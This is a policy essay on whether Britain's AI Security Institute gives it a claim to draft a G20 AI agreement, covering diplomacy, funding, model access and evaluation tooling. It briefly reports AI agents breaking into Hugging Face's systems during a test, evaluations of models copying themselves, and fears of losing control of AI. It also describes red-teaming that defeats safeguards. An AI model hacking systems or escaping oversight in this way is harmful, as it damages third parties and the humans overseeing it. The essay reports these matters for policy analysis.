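# The UK AI Security Institute and Britain's claim to draft an international AI agreement

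## What the institute does, and how states come to draft agreements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that studies and tests advanced AI. It works mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and developers often let its staff examine a model before its public release. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to adopt an AI agreement, the Manchester Compact, at their November summit. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham also offered other countries the institute's help in making frontier models safe. The offer raises an old question about diplomacy, which is whether states will let the one that knows most about a subject write the agreement.

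### A testing body without legal powers

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government that assessed AI risks. At the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Ministers split the taskforce's work between the institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The institute took the safety research and the evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The department kept the search for new uses of AI in public services.

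Ministers wanted above all to avoid being caught unprepared. In the foreword to the founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". According to the launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's first job was to quickly build ways to test the next year's models before launch, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework". The government also promised that the research would inform policymaking in Britain and abroad. The institute was therefore meant to influence other governments from the beginning, though nobody at the time mentioned writing agreements.

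The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute and, in February 2025, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The trade publication Computing, in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* (2025), reported a turn towards crime and security. The institute's mission, according to the government's current *AI Security Institute* page, is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The plural "governments" fits the international ambition of 2023.

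The institute's place in Whitehall has changed more than its work. In July 2026 Burnham, then newly in office, abolished the technology department and shared out its functions. In the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others. Two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named its destination as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which houses the prime minister's own staff together with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. AISI is therefore in the section of the Cabinet Office that works most closely with the prime minister. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, leads that section, as Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*.

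The same office contains a new AI Taskforce, which is meant to use AI for economic growth and better public services. Lord Vallance chairs it, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The office now houses both AI testing and AI promotion, which Sunak's ministers had separated in 2023.

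The institute's closeness to the prime minister helps it get his attention quickly. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read to a committee of MPs from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned him, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A foreign delegation might be less comfortable with the arrangement, because the scientists who measure the danger now work beside the politicians who propose how to deal with it. A government that dislikes the proposal therefore has a reason to question the measurements.

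AISI lacks legal force. According to an early description published by the UK Parliament, the institute "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation." Writing in Tech Policy Press, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel developers to give it access to their models and depends on their goodwill, which only legislation would change. Developers let AISI test models before release under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026).

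MPs have begun to press for statutory powers to access AI models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a section on the lack of such powers. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposed giving them to a separate regulator rather than to AISI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

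MPs who admire AISI's expertise do not think this expertise qualifies the institute to set the rules in Britain. A foreign diplomat could fairly ask why British measurements should carry more weight in an international agreement than British MPs would give them in domestic rules. The parallel is loose, because Britain has ministers who answer to Parliament for such choices and there is no international equivalent.

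### How a negotiating text comes about

The rules for choosing who writes the first draft of an international agreement are fairly loose. States usually begin by agreeing on a mandate, which sets the subject, the participants and sometimes a deadline. Delegations then go through a draft line by line and put square brackets around any words that one of them disputes. They finish when they have removed the brackets or run out of time. A draft can reach the delegations in several ways, and a long negotiation may use most of them.

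Any delegation can write a draft agreement and circulate it without permission, but the draft matters only if the others agree to work from it, and they may reply with drafts of their own. Other delegations assume that a state drafting alone has served its own interests, so experienced sponsors look for co-sponsors from other regions before they show a draft to everyone.

When there are many rival drafts and amendments, the chair may write a compromise, known as a chair's text, usually with a secretariat's help. Delegations agree to negotiate from it without giving up their objections to its contents. In 1975, for example, the chairs of the three main committees at the United Nations conference on the law of the sea each wrote part of a "single negotiating text" to replace many competing proposals.

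A secretariat can also draft an agreement. Its officials work for the organisation rather than a member state, which makes their wording easier to accept, and they remember what delegations said years earlier. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, who headed the secretariat of the world trade talks then under way, put forward a complete draft agreement, filling the remaining gaps with his own compromises. The draft still needed governments' approval, and the large trading powers bargained over agriculture for two more years, but much of it survived into the agreements that created the World Trade Organization.

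Sometimes a few delegations negotiate a deal privately and bring it back to the full conference. A small group works faster than a plenary of 190 states, and its members can make concessions they would not offer in public. But the states left out still need to agree to the deal, and they may resent it. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a group of leaders negotiated an accord overnight, several excluded governments objected, and the full conference agreed only to "take note" of it.

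Experts write most of a technical annex, the part of an agreement that sets measurements, thresholds, test methods or monitoring procedures, because few diplomats could. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, has an annex that lists the controlled chemicals in three schedules. States adopt such an annex together with the treaty, so the final decision is still theirs. Experts often have more freedom afterwards. Under the same convention, a technical change to the annex takes effect if the organisation's executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days, while an amendment to the main articles requires a conference and ratification. An annex can therefore keep up with science in a way that the main text cannot, and experts gain steady influence over what the annex contains.

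### Treaties and political compacts

Who must accept a text depends on its type. A treaty creates obligations in international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference can adopt the wording by a two-thirds majority unless it chooses another rule. Many conferences prefer consensus, meaning that no one present formally objects. Adoption does not yet bind any state; each decides whether to join, normally by signing and then ratifying. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and an American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it comes into force among them.

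A G20 declaration has none of this formal structure behind it. The G20 has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. Its presidency rotates among countries, and the presiding government's officials circulate the drafts. Officials called sherpas negotiate the text on their leaders' behalf until the summit, where the leaders adopt it by consensus. No parliament ratifies the declaration and no court enforces it, so a government that ignores it risks, at most, damage to its reputation.

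The word "compact" has no settled legal meaning. The Global Compact for Migration of 2018, which most members of the United Nations endorsed, describes itself as non-binding. A compact that leaders adopt at a G20 summit would normally be a non-binding political agreement too. The Commons committee asked for an international convention on AI, which would be a treaty and take much longer to negotiate.

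A political declaration can be as hard to get as a treaty. A treaty can come into force among willing states while others stay outside, but a consensus declaration needs every government to agree, even though it requires less of each. Any member of the G20 can therefore hold up a sentence. When G20 finance ministers met in Bengaluru in February 2023, Russia and China rejected two paragraphs on the war in Ukraine, and India, which held the presidency, issued a chair's summary instead of a joint communiqué. A chair's summary lets the presidency publish the words it wanted, but it must admit that not everyone agreed to them.

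### What it means to hold the pen

Drafting authority is the accepted power to write the text from which other states negotiate, and to revise it as they object. Any government can publish a draft, but it has drafting authority only when other states mark up that draft rather than their own. The power to revise matters as much as the power to write the first draft, because whoever revises the text after each round decides which objections to meet and how, which compromise to try, and what to leave vague.

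This power is limited, since a party can still refuse the result. It is valuable because states will accept many terms they would not have written themselves. Most delegations leave such terms as drafted, because every change they demand uses up time and goodwill they might need for something else.

Three other kinds of standing can look like drafting authority. The host of a summit chooses the guests and the schedule, but the guests may have already finished the text elsewhere. An expert adviser tells negotiators what is true or feasible, but the negotiators decide what to write. Delegates may all mention a widely respected institution in their speeches and still leave its proposals out of the draft. All three can help a government get the job of drafting, and Britain had some claim to each after Bletchley Park.

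Burnham described Britain's role modestly. He told MPs that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and spoke of a "convening role" in the G20, according to the transcript that Byrne published. He also set out four principles to start a discussion among governments, and 10 Downing Street announced that AISI would publish details on new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. States bid to draft an agreement by presenting principles and standards to other governments before talks begin. Britain will have secured that role only when other governments start editing its document.

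### Why some states lead negotiations

In a 1991 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Oran Young distinguished three kinds of leadership that shape international agreements. Structural leaders turn material power into bargaining leverage. A leader acting for a large economy, for example, can offer access to it, or threaten to withdraw that access, until others consent. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to frame the issue, invent formulas that several sides can accept, and assemble support for them. Intellectual leaders produce a way of understanding the problem that the negotiators come to share, which affects what they think they are bargaining about.

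Young was writing about individuals, and an intellectual leader in his sense need not represent a state. Later scholars have applied his categories to governments, which is only a small stretch. He stressed that ideas take effect slowly because they have to displace older habits of thought, whereas structural and entrepreneurial leaders work within the bargaining itself. He expected the three kinds of leader to interact, since an idea usually needs someone with power or skill to get it into an agreement.

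AISI's work fits intellectual leadership well. If officials in several capitals describe AI risk in terms of the capabilities AISI tests for, Britain has shaped their thinking before any negotiation opens. Structural leadership in AI belongs mainly to the United States, the home of OpenAI and Anthropic. The US president has dismissed international guardrails, as WSOC-TV reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham claims entrepreneurial leadership through his convening role.

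Jonas Tallberg argued in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2010 that the chair of a negotiation often influences its outcome for two reasons. The first is private information. Delegations hide from one another how far they would compromise, because a rival who knew would push them that far. They are more willing to confide in a chair who is trying to find a deal, so the chair may be the only person who knows what deal is possible. The second is control of procedure. The chair decides when to meet, in what order to take the issues, when to produce a compromise text and when to announce that the parties have agreed. Tallberg found that chairs use these advantages to rescue agreements that would otherwise fail, and also to tilt them towards their own preferences. Their influence is limited because the parties still have to accept the outcome and will stop confiding in a chair who abuses their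 trust.

Tallberg's account makes Britain's claim hard to judge, because the G20 presidency will give British officials private information and procedural control in 2027 whether or not AISI exists. The United States has the same advantages in 2026. If a British draft becomes the basis of the Manchester Compact, the presidency alone might explain it. Better evidence of AISI's contribution would be other governments adopting British wording in talks Britain did not chair, or keeping that wording after Britain's presidency ended.

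AISI also has private information, because it learns from confidential tests what unreleased models can do. This differs from a chair's private knowledge of what governments will concede. Test results might persuade a reluctant government that a danger is real, but they do not show what that government would take in exchange for accepting inspections.

Intellectual leadership might substitute for the structural and entrepreneurial kinds where negotiators cannot describe a problem without the experts and have no firm interests to defend. States might then accept a British text because of what British testers know. This looks less likely where governments understand the problem well enough and disagree about who should bear the burden.

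One position is that Britain's technical standing gives it a claim to draft the agreement. A second is that this standing earns Britain influence over the technical annexes but leaves the main text to political bargaining. A third is that Britain's standing depends too heavily on American companies and the American government to support any leading role.

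## The case that technical standing gives Britain a claim to draft

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body for testing frontier models. British officials should therefore know better than most which promises about AI a government could check, and other states might save time and avoid mistakes by negotiating from a British draft. Few people who praise AISI make this argument in full.

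In December 2025, a Labour writer came close to arguing that technical standing gives Britain a claim to draft. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, the writer called for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people, and described Britain as "uniquely well placed to lead in negotiating" it. The reason given was AISI, the first institute of its kind and a model for others, including those in the United States and China.

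In a BBC interview in October 2026, Microsoft president Brad Smith called Britain the country "in the best position to advance AI safety standards and even rules" and pointed to AISI's work as evidence, according to Coates in *UK best placed to lead on global AI safety rules*. The rules he had in mind would require companies to report incidents and tell the victims, and would have independent government bodies evaluate new AI technology, as ITPro reported in *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*.

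Microsoft would have to follow such rules, so Smith's endorsement carries some weight, but he also has an interest in who writes them. He told the BBC that the US government does not view Britain the way it views the European Union, which has passed a binding AI law. An American company might well prefer a British author for the same reason. Smith's good opinion of Britain also cannot rest on AISI alone, because he was recommending the country before AISI existed. In 2023, according to City AM's *Get the companies under control!*, he told a London audience that Britain could present a "new paradigm" for AI safety at its coming summit.

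The politicians closest to AISI have claimed less for it. Rishi Sunak, who created it, said in an interview carried by The Indian Express that checking AI companies was "the job of democratic institutions", which is a reason for any democracy to test models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech on 12 October 2026 that AISI's scientists were testing the newest models "to identify risks early", as The Tribune reported in *Build machines that serve us*. According to Coates, he also planned to argue that Britain must develop more technology of its own to have a greater say over how AI shapes the future. This suggests that he does not think testing alone gives Britain that say.

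The technology trade association techUK welcomed new money for AISI in *Budget Bytes* because it would bring "more credibility on the global stage". Credibility can persuade other governments to consider a British draft, but they may still prefer to work from their own.

### Burnham's "honest broker"

Burnham (2026) made the fullest official case in *PM speech at UNGA*, his first address to the United Nations General Assembly, on 22 September. He claimed Britain had "a unique position as an honest broker". In support, he said Britain was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the European Union, and worked with China, India and Brazil. It also sat on the Security Council and belonged to the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries.

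Burnham mentioned AISI only after this list, when he turned to the risks of AI, and described it as "working hand in glove with the US and the leading labs". He then compared AI with the 2008 financial crisis. G20 governments had agreed principles, he said, and each had applied them at home in its own way. He wanted the same approach to produce "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI. The Foreign Secretary repeated that aim at the Security Council the next day. In FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister made a slightly broader claim for AISI, stressing that it shares its expertise, testing capabilities and research.

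Most of Burnham's argument would have survived without AISI, but it would have been less distinctive. France has a permanent seat on the Security Council too, and is a member of the European Union, while Japan and Canada have good relations with most of the governments on his list. Burnham made the honest-broker claim while discussing health and climate, where diplomatic ties would support it equally well. AISI gives other states a reason to turn to Britain on AI in particular, because a broker with its own testers can tell two delegations whether a proposed compromise would work without relying on a company's word.

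The words "hand in glove" are awkward for a broker, however. If the hardest disagreement is between Washington and Beijing, China has to believe that Britain would treat it fairly, and a testing body that works so closely with the American government offers little reassurance. Burnham had declined to join an initiative on global AI rules led by Norway, Finland and other countries, which had more than 20 supporters. In September Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said that AISI's special access to American models was "partly why" the government would want to stay in step with the United States, Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Jones thought Britain should sign anyway and offer to broker an agreement with Washington. If he was right about the motive, the expertise that qualifies Britain as a broker also makes it more cautious about which initiatives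 it joins.

Burnham's comparison with 2008 also limits AISI's part. Diplomats need little help from scientists to write short principles that each government then applies as it likes, but they need much more to write standards, which have to be specific enough for someone to test. AISI therefore adds most to the standards in "principles and standards".

### Access to unreleased models

AISI's most valuable asset is its access to models that other governments have not seen. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers, according to parliamentary information in *英国将加强网络防御*, a Chinese news report by ITHome. Some findings led to changes before release. The government also signed broad, non-binding memorandums of understanding with the three named companies in 2025. In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to MPs about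 "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October Narayan said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not specify them all, according to The Indian Express.

The testers get much more access than an ordinary customer. In some tests they try to defeat a model's safeguards, sometimes with software that sends thousands of automated prompts. In others they ask the developer to remove safeguards so that they can measure what the model can do rather than what it refuses to do. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, the testers ran OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. They also work with the developers, who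 hear about the weaknesses and try to fix them.

The Indian Express reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train and build the leading models. They know a great deal about how the models that companies hand over behave, but much less about the decisions that produced them. Burnham's office wants more access. British officials have told AI leaders that they expect "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times, though AISI has no legal power to insist on it.

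AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 did more than any other to raise its standing. Anthropic had announced the model but withheld it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, The Indian Express reported. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and a later model, Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

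AISI's work on Mythos is good evidence for Britain's case. The model's developer thought it too dangerous to release but trusted AISI to attack it, and AISI produced useful results within days. For a short time, Britain's was the only official assessment available to governments from outside the United States.

The same episode also exposed two weaknesses. First, AISI had tested an early version of the model, and the commentator thezvi pointed out in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that a later AISI report found a substantial gap between that version and the final one. Anyone drafting a rule based on pre-release tests would need to say which version counts and when a developer must submit it again. Second, if no other foreign government can test a model, none can check AISI's results, and a sceptical delegation would have to take Britain's word for them. Exclusive access is also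 easy to lose. In September, Anthropic shared its next version, Mythos 5.1, with no organisation outside the United States, and by October Narayan was describing weeks of talks to "retain access".

### Inspect

AISI's software is a more secure asset because neither the US government nor American AI companies can withdraw it. AISI released Inspect, its open-source framework for writing and running evaluations, in 2024. Any government, company or university can download and change it without asking permission.

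In Inspect, an evaluator describes a test as a task with a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of questions or assignments, usually with the correct answers. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. A simple solver sends each question once and records the reply. A more elaborate one might prompt the model to make a plan, give it the use of an isolated computer, and let it continue until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or messages. The scorer marks each answer by comparing it with the correct one. For open-ended questions, it may use a second AI model to do the marking.

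In a hacking test, for example, the dataset contains the assignment, which is to break into a practice server and find a secret code that the evaluator has hidden there. The solver gives the model a command line and a fixed number of messages in which to use it. The scorer then checks whether the model's final answer contains the code. Inspect repeats this for every assignment, averages the scores and logs each message and command.

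Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can replace one without changing the others. A second laboratory can run the same task on a different model. It can also keep the assignments and scoring but write a better solver, to find out whether the first laboratory underestimated the model. When two teams get different results, they can compare logs to look for where the runs diverged, which would help governments that disagreed about a model's abilities.

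Inspect already has users outside the British government. METR, an American non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has moved its work to Inspect. Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI models, has done the same. AISI and its partners also maintain a public collection of ready-made tests in the Inspect format.

Widely used software can become a standard without anyone deciding that it should. If most evaluators already write their tests in the Inspect format, a negotiator who has to define an acceptable evaluation can refer to a practice that the experts know. A delegation that proposes something else is asking those experts to rewrite their tests and retrain their staff. Britain would then have shaped the agreement through a default that few delegations had noticed.

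This influence is narrow. Inspect lets its users run tests, but they must decide which dangers to test for and which results should delay a release. Two governments could run the same test and draw opposite conclusions about what the developer must do. Britain also cannot control the users, who could copy the software at any time and develop it without AISI. That freedom is one reason a wary government might adopt Inspect.

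### Staff and money

Published figures for AISI's budget look inconsistent mainly because they cover different periods. The government allocated £240 million to the institute in the June 2025 Spending Review, as part of a £2 billion AI programme, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the programme runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so AISI's share is £60 million a year if spent evenly. Mint puts the annual budget at about £66 million. The small difference may only mean that the figures refer to different years.

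The larger figure of £360 million comes from the profile in The Indian Express and is probably a total since 2023. The government gave AISI's predecessor, the taskforce, an initial £100 million, which together with the £240 million would account for most of it. Adding the £240 million to the £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 gives exactly £360 million, but the newspaper published its figure months before that announcement.

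The October money is therefore additional. The Treasury announced it on 24 October, four days before the Budget, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said it would pay for testing new systems and for "developing technical standards", but did not give a period for the spending. If spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year and bring AISI's annual budget to about £100 million. The reference to standards is the clearest sign that the government is paying AISI to help write rules as well as to test models.

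AISI had about 100 employees in the spring of 2026 and a budget of at least £600,000 per employee. Pay below the senior leaders was capped at £145,000, so most of the money must go on other things, presumably including computing power, building tests and grants to outside researchers. Many employees have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their government job a "tour of duty", according to The Indian Express. Their commitment is good for AISI's reputation, but the phrase suggests that some will leave after a few years, which would be a handicap in a long negotiation.

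The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the US government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That matches the Spending Review figure of £60 million, or about $80 million at the exchange rate The Indian Express used. The October money will widen the gap.

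Britain's advantage over the American centre shows how seriously its government takes the work, but it is a poor guide to which government is better placed. The White House did not need a large testing budget in September, when it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had finished with them. The centre's budget also leaves out much of the US government's expertise in AI, since intelligence agencies and national laboratories employ their own experts. Britain's spending does give it a lead over most of the G20, where few governments could assemble a comparable team before the Manchester summit.

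### From expertise to authority

None of these assets is itself a right to draft, so supporters of the British claim have to explain how they could lead to one. In the most plausible route, British officials would know what governments can measure and use that knowledge to propose the first workable text. They would then supply the tools other states use to comply, and eventually earn enough trust to judge disputed facts.

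Knowing what can be measured is useful because many attractive promises are impossible to check. If a delegation proposed that developers prove a model safe before releasing it, AISI could explain that nobody knows how to do that. AISI warned Burnham in a November 2026 letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A negotiator who knows this can instead ask for something achievable, such as a specified test and a report of its results.

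Burnham wants humans to stay in control of AI, and he worries most about systems that build their successors with little human involvement. AISI knows least about this work, however, because it happens inside the companies, during training and research that AISI's staff do not get to see. They can examine the resulting model and ask the company what happened, but an agreement about the process itself would need information that Britain does not regularly have.

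Measurements also go out of date. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber test, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. If tests go out of date this quickly, Britain's position is in one respect stronger, because other governments will need someone who can keep replacing them, and few could do it themselves. But a British draft that included the tests in its main text could be technically obsolete by the time leaders adopted it.

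Expertise should give Britain a head start on the second step, tabling the first workable text. Many governments lack the technical staff to write a rival text. If AISI publishes its standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, as 10 Downing Street has announced, delegations will have something definite to amend while other governments are still hiring technical staff.

Norway, Finland and their partners weaken this argument because, by September, they had gathered more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, around their own proposal without a testing body as well funded as AISI. A state evidently does not need the best testing body to propose rules or attract support for them. The British standards may turn out to be more precise, but they will work only if governments are willing to accept them. Burnham's four principles include checks by independent experts on how developers manage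 risks. AISI can say how long those experts would need and what they should look at, but its scientists have no special insight into the political question of whether the American government would let foreigners do the checking.

Britain could gain more lasting influence by supplying the tools for compliance. Inspect is already available, and Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries. Narayan has suggested that Britain might combine AISI's expertise with the country's experience in semiconductor design to develop AI verification, meaning ways to confirm that AI systems comply with rules and safety standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that he presented this as something for the future. Officials who learn to test models with British tools, and perhaps British trainers, will come to share British ideas about what a good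 test is, and may then prefer an agreement that fits the way they already work.

Australia is an early example of such help. AISI's Jade Leung visited in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. British advice probably contributed, although Australian ministers had reasons of their own. But a country with its own testers needs Britain less and can write its own amendments. The more successfully AISI teaches other governments, the less its expertise will set Britain apart. That may be an excellent result for AI safety, and Burnham might be content with it, but it makes AISI's expertise a weak basis for a lasting claim to draft an agreement.

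If one government accuses another of allowing a developer to release a model that breaks the agreement, someone has to establish what the model can do. A state that others trusted to do this would also have a strong claim to revise the text, because it would know where the wording had failed.

AISI has earned some of this trust. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including those of companies whose goodwill it needs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Both are good signs that AISI is willing to embarrass developers. A foreign government would worry more about AISI's independence from the British state. AISI works with Britain's security agencies, recruits from them, and keeps much of its research private. It now reports to the centre of a government that wants a particular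 agreement. The Treasury's October package also included up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. That laboratory is separate from AISI, but the gift means the government benefits from two companies that its testers would have to judge.

A judge also needs evidence that a party may not want to provide, but AISI sees a model only if the developer agrees. An accused company could refuse, or its government could ask it to. Several national institutes could share the job instead, each running the same test and publishing its logs, perhaps through the International Network that Britain coordinates. Inspect would make this much easier to organise. However, the other judges would then have as good a claim as Britain to suggest changes to the text.

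## The case that expertise earns the technical annexes but not the main text

If several countries can run the same tests, none of them can claim the right to draft a whole agreement because of its laboratory. Their scientists may still be the best people to write the parts about testing. On this middle view, AISI could shape the definitions, thresholds and test methods of an AI agreement, while governments negotiated their commitments, how to enforce them, who joins and when the agreement takes effect.

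Some British officials already seem to be planning along these lines. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a plan with two stages. The first would set technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. The second, a formal global agreement, would come later because the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, also thinks that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both countries on board. AISI can do a lot towards the standards, but diplomats will have to win over Washington and Beijing.

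### HUDERIA and the Council of Europe's AI convention

The closest precedent in AI also began with British experts. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Governments and companies can use an accompanying method, called HUDERIA, to work out what an AI system might do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

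A Council of Europe committee did the groundwork for both the treaty and the HUDERIA method between 2019 and 2021. Its policy group asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to prepare the original proposal for the method, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The institute set out its ideas in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, written to support the committee's early work on the treaty. In 2022 and 2023 it advised the Council's secretariat and experts as they drafted the method, according to the Council of Europe (2024). Queen Mary University of London's *Council of Europe collaboration* also credits the university's own researchers, member and observer states, and civil society organisations with contributing at this stage.

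HUDERIA has four parts. Its users study the AI system and its setting, consult the people it may affect, assess the possible harms, and plan how to reduce them. They judge each harm by how serious it is, how many and what kind of people it affects, whether it can be reversed, and how likely it is. The Turing's proposal already contained the first three parts in much the same form, so the experts' design survived several years in a committee of governments.

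Government delegations, including Britain's, wrote the convention itself, under a Swiss chair and with the secretariat's help. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, credits Britain with helping to build political consensus. The delegations argued hardest about private companies. They required each party to apply the convention to its public authorities but let each party decide how to deal with companies. They also left out national defence and exempted activities that protect national security. An expert in risk assessment could have explained what each exception would leave uncovered, but had no means of persuading a government to drop it.

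By January 2023 the delegations had separated the general duty to assess and manage risks from the method for doing so. The duty became Article 16 of the convention, and the method became a separate document without legal force. Governments adopted the convention in May 2024, six months before their committee adopted the method.

HUDERIA is not legally binding, so a party to the convention may use it, adapt it or ignore it, as long as the party meets the convention's own requirements on risk. The Council of Europe also states that HUDERIA is not "intended as an interpretative aid" for the convention. Lawyers often turn to accompanying documents when a treaty's wording is vague, and without that statement they might have argued that "assess the risks" means "assess them as HUDERIA does". The method still had to go to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, for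 approval in February 2025. Its supporting checklists followed a year later.

The precedent supports the middle position fairly well. British experts got much of their design into the technical document but, as far as the public record shows, had no comparable influence on the treaty. AISI should not be expected to do equally well with a binding annex, though. Governments had little reason to worry about HUDERIA because they were free to ignore it. The Turing also had a commission from an international committee, whereas AISI would be writing from inside the office of a prime minister who wants a particular result.

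### Dividing up an AI agreement

An AI agreement would first have to say which systems and dangers it covers. AISI could tell negotiators which dangers anyone knows how to test for. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests that compare models with PhD-level experts at planning laboratory work, and others that give models simplified tasks in AI research and in copying themselves to other computers. Ministers would decide which of these dangers belong in the agreement, as they have decided which ones AISI works on. Rachovitsa argues that changing "safety" to "security" in AISI's name narrowed its work to threats from malicious actors. She overstates this, since AISI's letter to Burnham in November 2026 was largely about losing control of AI, but she is right that politicians made the change for political reasons.

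The G20 has also begun to settle the question of scope without Britain in the chair. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September 2026 all G20 members backed American-led principles that favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical ones. Burnham is worried about systems that do not exist yet, so British diplomats will have to negotiate around that wording before anyone needs AISI's definitions.

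AISI is well suited to writing those definitions. Drafters have to define when a modified model counts as a new one, and a vague definition would let a company avoid the rules. Negotiators often borrow such wording from specialists. The Council of Europe's definition of an AI system, for example, closely follows one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had agreed a few months earlier. Lawyers would probably write the definition of "developer" themselves, because it determines who is responsible when one company trains a model and another adapts and sells it.

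On developers' duties, AISI can list what a careful company is able to do before a release. But a G20 compact cannot bind companies directly, so each government would have to pass a law or put pressure on its own companies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home. Other delegations may therefore ask why they should promise to impose duties that British law does not.

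Incident reporting needs a form, and AISI could write a good one. It would cover which model was involved, what the model did, what access it had and which records survive. But the rules on when developers must report are unsettled. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A Commons committee chair later asked the government what reporting requirements existed for such incidents, in a letter that UK Parliament published. American federal law does not require developers to report such incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines either, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. In October, British ministers were still considering a legal duty to report, as Chatham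 House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted.

Diplomats would have to decide who receives a report, how soon, and whether the governments of foreign victims see it. A country where the developers are based will probably want reports shared less widely than a country that only uses their products.

If AISI wrote the qualifications for independent checkers, other delegations might worry that it would write them to suit itself. Ministers would have to decide whether foreigners may do the checking and what happens after a bad result. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that the companies at the White House promised outside auditors and a team to verify their internal monitoring, so the American government could argue that it already has checks.

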